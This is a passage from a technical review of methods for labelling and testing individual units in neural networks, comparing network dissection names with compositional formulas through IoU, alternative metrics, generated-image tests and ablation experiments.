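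Longer formulas can score higher even for a unit that responds to nothing in particular. Suppose a dataset has 4,000 photographs, ten for each of 400 kinds of scene, and a unit fires across the whole of 20 photographs picked at random. Those 20 will probably belong to almost 20 different scenes. A scene that contains one of them has an IoU of 1/(20 + 10 − 1) = 0.034. Joining three such scenes with OR gives 3/47 = 0.064, and joining ten gives 10/110 = 0.091. These scores are similar to those of real units, although the formulas don't describe anything the unit detects.

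The example is extreme, because real units seldom fire on whole photographs and real datasets are larger. With 100 photographs of each scene instead of ten, the best chance matches would score only about 0.01 for one scene and 0.02 for ten. So chance probably explains little of the average score of 0.059 for single concepts. It could explain more of the later gains, because some concepts are very rare. In the same collection of images, 12 of the 1,105 concepts appear in fewer than five photographs.

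### Controls that would separate the parts

Three experiments could measure how much of the rise is built in, and each removes something different.

- Shuffled activations: pair each unit's activation maps with the wrong photographs and run the search again. The maps keep their shapes and sizes but lose any connection to the pictures. If the average then rose from 0.01 to 0.03, roughly half of the real gain of 0.04 would come from the search itself.
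- Untrained networks: run the search on a network with random weights. Its units can still respond to brightness or edges, so this control also removes the credit for matches that need no learning.
- Held-out images: find the formula on one half of the photographs and score it on the other. In the example with 20 random photographs, the ten-scene formula would drop from 0.091 to about 0.004 on new photographs.

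Another advantage of the held-out test is that the score can fall when a formula gets longer. If the tenth concept matched only by luck, the nine-concept formula will probably do better on the new images. The test is hard to run for rare concepts, since splitting five photographs leaves two or three in each half. It also doesn't distinguish precise descriptions from loose ones. If a unit really fires on 7 per cent of the pixels of slot machines, adding "OR slot machine" will still raise the score on new photographs.

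Mu and Andreas choose and score their formulas on the same images. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) recommend using different images to find a description and to test it, to avoid overfitting (fitting accidents of one set of images). La Rosa and colleagues come closest to running a control. They applied their method to untrained networks and got the default labels, but they report only which kinds of label the search returned, not how much the IoU rose with formula length.

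### Other ways to compare the same masks

IoU combines two kinds of error, firing outside the concept and missing part of it. Other measures separate them. In the definitions that La Rosa and colleagues use, detection accuracy is the share of the formula's pixels where the unit fires, and activation coverage is the share of the unit's firing pixels that the formula covers. The toy unit from the earlier sections gives these values:

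| Formula | IoU | Detection accuracy | Activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.154 | 120/400 = 30% | 120/500 = 24% |
| lamp OR candlestick | 0.222 | 200/600 = 33% | 200/500 = 40% |
| (lamp OR candlestick) AND NOT street | 0.250 | 190/450 = 42% | 190/500 = 38% |

An OR can never lower activation coverage, because it only adds pixels to the formula. An AND NOT can never raise it. Detection accuracy can move either way. If $D$ is detection accuracy and $A$ is activation coverage, then

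$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{D} + \frac{1}{A} - 1$$

For "lamp", this is 1/0.30 + 1/0.24 − 1 = 6.5, so the IoU is 1/6.5 = 0.154. The smaller value has more influence, so a label needs to do well on both to get a good IoU.

La Rosa and colleagues also use three measures that don't come from the pixel totals:

- Sample coverage is the share of photographs containing the concept in which the unit fires on it.
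- Explanation coverage is the share of photographs where the unit fires in which it fires on the concept.
- Label masking tests whether the unit responds in the same way when only the named region is visible. They hide the rest of the photograph, run the network again, and compare the unit's old and new activations by cosine similarity at the places where it originally fired.

Six tests compared network dissection's one-word names with formulas of up to three concepts. The table gives the averages for the ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column also includes five tests on other networks or with the Pascal images, each with 50 randomly chosen units.

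| Measure | One-word names | Formulas | Tests where formulas averaged higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 (0.03) | 0.08 (0.03) | 6 of 6 |
| Detection accuracy | 0.15 (0.15) | 0.18 (0.10) | 2 of 6, with 1 tie |
| Activation coverage | 0.14 (0.17) | 0.15 (0.10) | 3 of 6 |
| Sample coverage | 0.58 (0.27) | 0.53 (0.25) | 0 of 6 |
| Explanation coverage | 0.14 (0.20) | 0.14 (0.15) | 1 of 6, with 2 ties |
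| Label masking | 0.62 (0.26) | 0.57 (0.22) | 1 of 6 |

The formulas do better than the names in every test on IoU, the measure that the search maximises, but in at most half of the tests on any other measure. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the formulas are only slightly better than the names, and attribute their higher IoU to their length.

Formulas may help more than their small gains in average detection accuracy and activation coverage suggest. One-word names average 0.15 and 0.14 on these measures. A unit with exactly those values would have an IoU of 0.08, but the actual average is 0.05, so many names must score much higher on one measure than on the other. For example, a label with a detection accuracy of 0.27 and an activation coverage of 0.03 has an IoU of only 0.03. The formulas' averages, 0.18 and 0.15, would give an IoU of 0.09, close to their actual 0.08, and their standard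 deviations on both measures are smaller. Formulas therefore probably raise IoU mainly by fixing labels that were much too narrow or much too broad for their unit, which is a real improvement for those units.

For the one-word names, the standard deviations are as large as the average detection accuracy and larger than the average activation coverage. They describe how much units differ, not how uncertain the averages are. If the averages cover all 512 units in the layer, the gap of 0.05 in label masking is about three times its standard error of 0.015, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation among units. With 50 units, as in the five other tests, the standard error would be about 0.05, and the same gap would mean little. The difference of 0.01 in activation coverage is negligible with either number of units. The averages are a poor guide to any single unit, because its one-word name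 can be much better or worse than its formula.

Label masking comes closest to an experiment, since it tests how the unit responds to a changed picture, but its measure, cosine similarity, ignores scale. If a unit's activations at two places drop from 8 and 4 to 4 and 2, the similarity is still 1, though the response has halved. La Rosa and colleagues considered a version that measures the size of the change, but found it hard to compare across units with different ranges of activation. Label masking also favors scene labels. In a photograph of a kitchen, the label "kitchen" covers the whole picture, so masking hides nothing and the similarity is perfect whatever the unit responds to. Most of network dissection's names in this test were scenes, which may be why they scored higher than the formulas.

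Harth's modified IoU, which La Rosa and colleagues describe, deals with scene labels by subtracting the overlap that would arise if the unit's firing were spread at random over the photograph. If a unit fires on 250 pixels of a photograph labelled "kitchen" throughout, all 250 overlap with the label, but so would any other 250 pixels. At full strength, the correction subtracts all 250, so the photograph contributes nothing to the score. This removes overlap that comes from covering a large area, but it doesn't correct for picking the best of billions of formulas.

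### A measure that falls as formulas grow

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, argue that IoU is unsuitable for comparing names with formulas, because the search maximises it and longer formulas always score higher. They propose detection accuracy instead, which they describe as a count of the photographs in which the unit fires on any part of the region the formula covers. A later measure with the same name counts pixels. A unit that fires on one corner of every lamp would score 100 per cent by photographs but perhaps 10 per cent by pixels. The 2021 description matches what La Rosa and colleagues later call sample coverage.

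The table compares one-word names with three-concept formulas across every unit in the last layer of four networks trained on scenes. It gives the share of units for which each scored higher. Some rows don't add up to 100 per cent because of ties.

| Network | IoU: name higher | IoU: formula higher | Detection accuracy: name higher | Detection accuracy: formula higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 56.5% | 43.2% |
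| AlexNet | 0% | 100% | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.05% | 99.95% | 53.8% | 45.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.05% | 99.95% | 56.5% | 42.8% |

Under IoU, the exceptions are one unit per network. Since the best formula can't score below the best name, these are probably ties or small differences in the software. Under detection accuracy, names and formulas are fairly evenly matched. The AlexNet result is puzzling because La Rosa and colleagues found that names averaged higher on sample coverage for that network, 0.32 against 0.22. But they tested only 50 units, and names can have the higher average even if formulas score higher on most units, so the results may be compatible.

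In ResNet-18, average detection accuracy generally fell as the maximum formula length increased from one to ten, while IoU rose. Makinwa and colleagues take this as evidence that the measure favours precise descriptions over wordy ones. However, detection accuracy can also fall when a formula becomes more complete. Suppose a unit fires on lamps in 90 of 100 photographs with lamps, and on candlesticks in 60 of 100 other photographs with candlesticks. "Lamp" scores 90 per cent and "lamp OR candlestick" scores 75 per cent. The longer formula describes the unit better because it includes something else the unit usually responds to, but detection accuracy doesn't reflect this improvement because it excludes the unit's activity outside the formula.

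Makinwa and colleagues also tried using detection accuracy during the search. When they chose the formula with the highest detection accuracy from the beam, 438 of the 512 units in ResNet-18 ended up with a single word, and they concluded that the measure was better for evaluating formulas than for finding them. They then used IoU to guide the search and stopped as soon as a longer formula failed to improve detection accuracy. Formula lengths then varied more, and 245 units kept a single word. They inspected these units by hand and judged that the word summed up the theme of the longer formula for 179 of them, while for the other 66 the longer formula had merely failed to score higher.

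The stopping rule is attractive because nobody has to choose a maximum length. But it stops at the first failure, so it misses any formula whose third concept would more than make up for the drop caused by the second. Makinwa and colleagues suggest allowing a small drop before stopping. The rule also misses whatever its measure misses, so it would stop at "lamp" for the unit that responds to lamps and candlesticks.

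### Do unique labels show specialised units?

Mu and Andreas also argue for longer formulas from the variety of the labels, which doesn't depend on IoU. When the maximum formula length increases from one to three, the share of labels that belong to only one unit rises from 42 to 97 per cent, and the average number of units per label falls from 2.61 to 1.03.

A large set of possible formulas would produce a high share of unique labels even if the labels were assigned at random. If each of the 512 units drew one of the 1,105 concepts at random, about 410 different labels would appear, and 79 per cent of them would each belong to only one unit. The real names are much more repetitive. If each unit drew one of the 12 billion three-concept formulas at random, the chance of any two units sharing one would be about 1 in 90,000.

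The repeated formulas are more informative. Four units in the layer share the formula "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", which would almost never happen unless their masks were very similar.

A better test of specialisation would score each unit's formula on the other units. Suppose unit A's formula scores 0.100 for A and 0.098 for B, while B's own formula scores 0.101 for B. The two labels are different, but A's describes B almost as well as B's own does. If A's formula instead scored 0.03 for B, the different labels would reflect a difference between the units. This test would need little extra computation because the search has already computed the masks.

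### Testing labels with generated images

A label should also hold for pictures that played no part in finding it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test this with images from a text-to-image model:

1. Insert the label into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of lamp", and generate 50 images.
2. Run the network on these images and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and average the unit's activation map for each image into one number.
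3. Compare the two sets of activations. The AUC is the chance that a generated image activates the unit more than a control image does. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the gap between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

The method was first checked on output units, whose correct labels are known. In four networks trained on ImageNet, 50 output units had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 with their true labels and 0.44 to 0.49 with random ones. Units responded similarly to generated images and real photographs of the same category, though slightly more strongly to the generated ones. Prompts asking for close-ups produced the images most like real photographs of objects, but a plain "photo of" worked better for scenes.

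They then tested labels from three of the methods described earlier (MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT) on 50 units near the end of each of six networks. The table gives the average AUC.

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
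| DINO ViT-S/8 (a vision transformer) | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Kopf and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle whether formulas explain units better than names do. They describe network dissection and Mu and Andreas's formulas but score neither, and they limited INVERT to one concept per label. Their AUC scores also favour INVERT, as they point out, because it chooses its labels by the same kind of AUC. On MAD, CLIP-Dissect came first in five of the six networks.

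MILAN's average AUC was never above 0.65, which is close to chance. Kopf and colleagues suspect this is partly because abstract descriptions such as "white areas" are hard for an image generator to depict. Formulas would raise a similar problem, since it isn't clear what a generator should draw for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

One could generate images for each part of a formula separately. For "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", the unit should respond to all three sets. If it ignored one, that would show that the search added that concept for a tiny gain in score. For the unit that seems to detect sports fields except football fields, generated football fields would show whether the exception holds.

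### Which scores notice a wrong label?

Oikarinen and colleagues wrote 18 ways of scoring a label in a common notation and tested whether each score drops when the label gets worse. In the missing labels test, they took the correct concept for a unit and deleted half of its labels at random. In the extra labels test, they added random false labels until the concept was twice as large. A score passes a test if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of units. They ran the tests on eight groups of units in image and language networks, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

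Two of the scores, precision and recall, correspond to detection accuracy and activation coverage from earlier in this section. The paper also includes a test on output units and other units whose correct label is known, scoring every pairing of a unit with a candidate label. The last column of the table shows how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and random scores give about 0.

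| Score | Notices missing labels | Notices extra labels | Ranking of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Detection accuracy | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| AUC, as used in INVERT and CoSy | 52.8% | 99.99% | 0.757 |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |

Their example of a unit that fires on pets shows why activation coverage and detection accuracy fail. The unit fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Animal" covers all of its firing, so activation coverage gives it the same perfect score as "pet". The unit fires on every dog, so detection accuracy gives "dog" a perfect score too. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

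Raters who judge whether a word fits a unit's most activating images measure only activation coverage. The Mechanical Turk votes on network dissection's names worked roughly this way, so they could catch a name that was wrong or too narrow but not one that was too broad.

The AUC in CoSy fails for a different reason. A rare concept makes up a tiny part of the comparison, so missing labels barely lower the score. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show dogs, and a unit responds to all ten more than to anything else. The AUC for "dog" is 1. If five of the dogs lose their labels, they join 9,990 other images in the comparison group, and the AUC falls only to 0.99975. This weakness is hard to avoid with generated images, because only they count as showing the concept, and the control photographs may contain unlabelled examples of it. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a score insensitive to missing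 labels is useful here, but favours labels that are too specific. For example, a unit that responds to all vehicles could get an excellent CoSy score for "garbage truck". They suggest using generated images to test for one kind of error and ordinary photographs for the other, then combining the results.

IoU does well in these tests, but they don't address the problem with longer formulas. The tests damage a fixed label at random, while the search picks the most helpful additions from thousands. IoU can be sensitive to random damage and still rise with every well-chosen concept. The results support using IoU to judge a given formula on images the search hasn't used, and that control is missing for the rise from 0.059 to 0.099.

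Oikarinen and colleagues also give some support to formulas in principle. They treat a polysemantic unit as one that fires for any of several concepts, so a label that names only one of them is too specific. A formula that joins the right concepts with OR describes such a unit more accurately and should get a higher score.

IoU's good result also depends on the unit firing rarely. As with OR, adding random pixels to a label raises its IoU if the unit fires on a large enough share of pixels relative to the current score. At the usual threshold of 0.5 per cent, random pixels almost never help. In the lowest of the five activation ranges, where a unit might fire on a third of all pixels, randomly extending an unrelated formula from half of the pixels to three quarters raises its IoU from 0.25 to 0.30. IoU would fail the extra labels test there, so it is a poor guide to whether a longer formula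 describes low activations better.

Correlation compares the label with the unit's actual activations, so it needs no threshold, and it did best at ranking correct labels. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to two problems with thresholding: it discards information, and it is hard to find one threshold that suits every unit.

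## Do names and formulas predict what the network does?

IoU and most of the other scores compare a label with a unit's activations, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the unit affects the network's answers. The usual test is ablation, which sets a unit's output to zero and runs the network again. If a unit named "snow" helps the network recognise ski resorts, ablating it should make the network miss some of them.

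### Switching off the units that a scene depends on

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ablated units in a VGG-16 trained on Places365. The network correctly classifies 53.3 per cent of new photographs into one of 365 scene categories.

They first named the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 by network dissection, with two changes. They set the activation threshold at the top 1 per cent of activations instead of the top 0.5 per cent, and they replaced human labels with the output of a segmentation network trained on ADE20K. A segmentation network can label any photograph, so they could probe the VGG-16 with photographs from Places365 itself. The vocabulary had 1,825 concepts, most of them the top, bottom, left or right half of a type of object. Units in the layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials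 and 8 colours.

The segmentation network's average IoU for objects is only 23.4 per cent, so a unit's score partly reflects errors in the masks. Unit 150, named "airplane", has an IoU of only 0.09. But when Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a threshold on its highest activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

They then ablated each unit in turn, without retraining, and recorded how much worse the network became at telling one scene from all the others. They ranked the units on training photographs and measured the damage on new ones, so chance features of the test images couldn't affect the ranking. For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

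| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important to ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the top four units lowered the ski resort figure to 64.0 per cent. Each percentage is the average of the network's accuracy on ski resorts and its accuracy on all other scenes. If the network rarely mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a figure of 81.4 per cent means it recognises about 63 per cent of ski resorts, and 53.5 per cent means it recognises about 7 per cent.

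Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent for that scene, while removing the other 492 reduced it by an average of only 3.6 per cent. Removing the 20 units for ski resorts lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. The 56-point loss on ski resorts accounts for only about 0.15 points of that, since the average covers 365 scenes, so other scenes must have lost accuracy too.

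The experiment shows that the network relies on a small number of units for each scene. It is weaker evidence for the names, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much removing them lowered accuracy and only then looked at their names. Snow and mountains suit a ski resort, but "sky" or "person" would also have seemed reasonable. Ablation also removes a unit's weaker activations, which carry much of its effect and which the name doesn't describe.

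Another experiment used adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. One attack that changed the answer from "ski resort" to "bedroom" lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activations changed most were those most important to the original scene and the false one.

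### Trees and doors in an image generator

Bau and colleagues also chose units by name in an experiment on a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of 512 random numbers into a realistic picture, in this case of a church. A unit in a generator is active before the picture exists, so a "tree" unit can only help draw a tree, not detect one. To name the units, they ran the segmentation network on the generated pictures and compared its masks with the places where each unit had been active.

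Removing the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree", out of 512 in one layer, reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent across 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

Conversely, forcing 20 "door" units to a high activation at one location could add a door to the picture there. The door's size and style depended on the building. Doors appeared most easily where there was already a window, and almost never in a tree or the sky.

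This is better evidence for the names than the ski resort experiment, since IoU picked the units and the name predicted the outcome. But it is only a partial success. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so units with lower scores for "tree" must also help draw trees. The name "door" doesn't predict what a unit will do unless we also know where in the picture it is active. In a generator trained on kitchens, Bau and colleagues found a unit that matches windows, but the generator often drew large windows without activating it.

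The result may not carry over to classifiers. In a generator, a unit can overlap with trees because it helped to produce them, so IoU partly measures the unit's effect. In a classifier, the image causes the activation, and the overlap does not show how later layers use that activation.

### Do selective units matter more?

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues had tested whether units that respond mainly to one category matter more than others (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, 2018). They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They scored each unit's preference for one category with the CCMAS formula, then ablated the unit and measured how much the network's loss increased.

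A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The correlation between selectivity and the damage from removing the unit was 0.095 for the digits network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

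They measured selectivity for the categories that the network was trained to recognise, not for features such as snow or wheels, and they say it is unclear whether their results apply to features. A snow unit would score low on their measure if it responded equally to ski resorts, glaciers and igloos. The damage also depends on how units are ablated. They found that fixing units at their average activation hurt the network more than setting them to zero.

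Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can sharply lower accuracy on particular scenes while barely changing overall accuracy. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and 15 per cent for bedrooms. With 365 scenes, a loss of 23 points on one lowers the average by 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the scene "waterfall" by 50 per cent.

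For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 per cent on at least one scene. The largest of 365 drops will be partly due to chance, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control. They rotated the layer at random, as in the rotation test, and removed the resulting mixtures of units one at a time. The worst drops were smaller than for the original units. Removing the five most important units for a scene lowered accuracy on it by about 28 per cent on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

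The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing a selective unit lowers overall accuracy less than removing a less selective one, but lowers accuracy more on the worst-affected scene. The drop on particular scenes is the more useful measure for a reader who wants to know what a "bed" unit does.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether a network needs selective units at all. They added a term to the training objective that discouraged units from responding selectively to particular categories. This raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by more than 2 per cent. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. So a network can perform well without selective units, but an ordinary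 network may still use the ones it has.

### Predicting which scene will suffer

Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether overlap scores predict the effect of an ablation. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights, removed each unit in the last convolutional layer in turn, and recorded which scene lost the most accuracy. They then trained a simple classifier on the units of three copies to predict that scene from the unit's IoU with every Broden concept, and tested it on the other two copies.

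It chose the right scene for 198 of the 512 units (38.67 per cent). Random guessing among the 365 scenes would be right for about one unit. Predictions from the units' selectivity for each scene were right for 195 units, and predictions from the correlation between each unit and the network's output for each scene were right for 196, so the three methods were about equally accurate.

This is good evidence that overlap carries information about what a unit does. But the classifier used about 1,200 scores per unit, and a single name would probably predict less well. Many of Broden's scene labels also probably match scenes the network was trained on, so a high IoU for "bedroom" nearly gives away the answer. A fairer test of object names would leave out the scene labels.

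### Accuracy when a unit fires

For each unit in their ResNet-18, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the photographs where that unit fires, without ablating the unit. Accuracy tended to be higher for units with higher IoUs (r = 0.31), and this correlation rose with the maximum formula length.

A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation between units, and it doesn't show that nameable units make the network more accurate. For example, a photograph dominated by a pool table is probably easy to classify, and the table's large, clear outline also makes it easy for a unit to get a high IoU. Accuracy and IoU would then rise together even if the network ignored the unit.

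Mu and Andreas ran the same analysis on a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained the network on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. It turns each sentence into 512 numbers and passes both sets, along with their products and differences, through two layers of 1,024 neurons. They examined the second layer.

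Its neurons produce one number per sentence pair, so whole pairs take the place of pixels. The probe dataset has 10,000 pairs, and a neuron fires on a pair if its activation is above zero. The concepts are the 2,000 most common words and a set of grammatical tags, such as "adverb". Each has one version for the first sentence and one for the second. Four more concepts record whether the two sentences share more than 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their words.

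Here the correlation was −0.60, so the neurons that formulas described best tended to fire on sentence pairs that the network classified less accurately. Mu and Andreas's explanation is that whether one sentence follows from another depends on what both mean, so a neuron that a few words can describe probably relies on a shortcut.

Neuron 39 is Mu and Andreas's clearest example. Its formula is mainly "nobody" in the second sentence, with an IoU of 0.465. The neuron's weights are +0.047 for "contradiction", −0.053 for "neither" and −0.117 for "follows". At an activation of 10, it would raise the score for "contradiction" by 1.64 relative to "follows", which multiplies the odds in favor of "contradiction" by about 5. In one pair, the first sentence describes three women preparing a meal and the second says that the ladies are cooking. When they changed the second to "Nobody but the ladies are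 cooking", the correct answer became "neither", but the network answered "contradiction".

The shortcut is real, but it may not explain the negative correlation. "Nobody" is one of the words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI, so the shortcut should usually give the right answer on SNLI pairs. Another explanation is that some neurons fire on most pairs, which makes high IoUs easy to get. Neuron 473 has an IoU of 0.586, higher than neuron 39, but its formula is true of almost any pair with a noun in the first sentence, unless the second contains "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Mu and Andreas mark its role as unclear. A neuron like this fires on the pairs that remain after the easy contradictions are removed, where accuracy is probably lower. Comparing only neurons that fire equally often would help to separate the two explanations.

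### Editing images to suit a formula

Mu and Andreas also used formulas to decide how to edit photographs. The layer they examined feeds directly into the scores for each scene, so the weight between a unit and a scene shows how strongly the unit counts for or against that scene. They looked for units with a large weight for some scene and a formula that seemed irrelevant to it, then edited photographs to activate or silence those units.

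| Edit | Change in the network's answer |
|---|---|
| Make the water blue | swimming hole → grotto |
| Paste an igloo into a corridor | corridor → clean room |
| Paste a cradle into a street | street → fire escape |
| Paste laundry machines onto a forest path | forest path → viaduct |

The first edit targets the unit with the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which counts towards "swimming hole". The second targets a unit that counts towards "clean room" and also responds to ice and igloos. The third probably targets the unit interpreted as a vertical-rail detector.

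They also tried the edits on an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161 trained on the same scenes. Blue water led several of these networks to answer "grotto", which suggests that the training photographs contain the bias. The igloo changed the answer only in the ResNet-18 they had examined, so they regard this effect as a quirk of that network. When they varied the size and position of the pasted objects, the igloo changed the answer quite reliably and the cradle less reliably. Objects that were too small did not change the answer.

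These examples show that a formula can lead a person to an edit that changes the network's answer in the expected way. They don't show how often this works, because Mu and Andreas chose a few cases and give no success rate. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper liked the examples but objected that the section had "no large-scale measurements". Measuring a success rate would require a rule, set in advance, for choosing units and edits. It would also require control edits, such as pasting in an object of the same size that the formula doesn't mention.

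The edits also don't show that the named unit caused the answer to change, because making water blue alters the activations of many units. If the answer still changed to "grotto" when the photograph was edited but the "not blue" unit was held at its original activation, other units must be enough to cause the change. Mu and Andreas warn readers to "avoid relying too heavily on these explanations as causal proof" that a network encodes a concept.

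### Removing units because of their labels

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced MILAN, uses labels to decide which units to remove, a test that the ski resort experiment doesn't include. A ResNet-18 was trained on images containing misleading text, so it learned to rely on the text. Its accuracy was 69.9 per cent on ordinary test images but 58.8 per cent on images with misleading text. The method selects every unit whose MILAN description contains "text", "word" or "letter" and removes these units one by one, starting with those that matter least on ordinary images. Accuracy on the misleading images rose by 4.9 points, recovering a little under half of the gap. The descriptions were therefore accurate enough to be useful, though the network still relied on text to some extent.

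*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares grouping the hidden units of a vision transformer by their activations with grouping them by their contributions, meaning how much they drive the output. In the deeper half of the network, removing activation groups linked to one category hurt performance on other categories more than on the intended one. Removing contribution groups had effects more specific to the intended category. This is a reason for caution about network dissection, which relies on activations alone, although the experiment tested groups of units without names.

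*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) has a more encouraging result. It ranks units by how strongly their reconstructions of one photograph concentrate on a cat's tail. With 70 per cent of the units removed, the probability of the correct category was 0.61 if the most tail-focused units went first, 0.83 if the order was random and 0.88 if the least tail-focused went first. A unit's preference for a region did predict its influence here, though knowing the region does not give the unit a name.

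*LINE* (2026) uses a language model to describe units, then tests the descriptions by using a generative model to erase the described object from a photograph while leaving the rest of the scene in place. Like the label masking of La Rosa and colleagues, this tests whether the object causes the activation, not whether the activation affects the network's answer.

Some of the clearest matches between a description and an effect come from language models. *ADAG* (2026) automatically groups and describes the neurons that contribute to a particular answer. In one example, the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Switching off the group described as the first part of a capital city's name makes "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 per cent. Switching off a group described as "Dallas Texas" lowers "Austin" to 52.7 per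 cent and raises "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Both effects fit the descriptions, but switching off most of the groups had little effect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that rescaling a single neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most examples.

A neuron in the middle of a network can be described by the inputs that activate it and by its effect on later layers. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tests these separately in language models, by removing parts of a neuron's input weights to see whether it still fires and parts of its output weights to see which concepts it still promotes. Network dissection and compositional formulas describe only the inputs. In the last layer, a unit's connection weights to each category show its effect, which is why Mu and Andreas could design their edits. In earlier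 layers, a unit's effect passes through many other units before it reaches the answer.

None of these experiments measures how well a logical formula predicts the damage from removing its unit. The classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained could be adapted to do this by predicting the worst-hit scene first from each unit's one-word name and then from its three-concept formula, on networks not used in training. If formulas explain units better than names do, the predictions based on formulas should be right more often.
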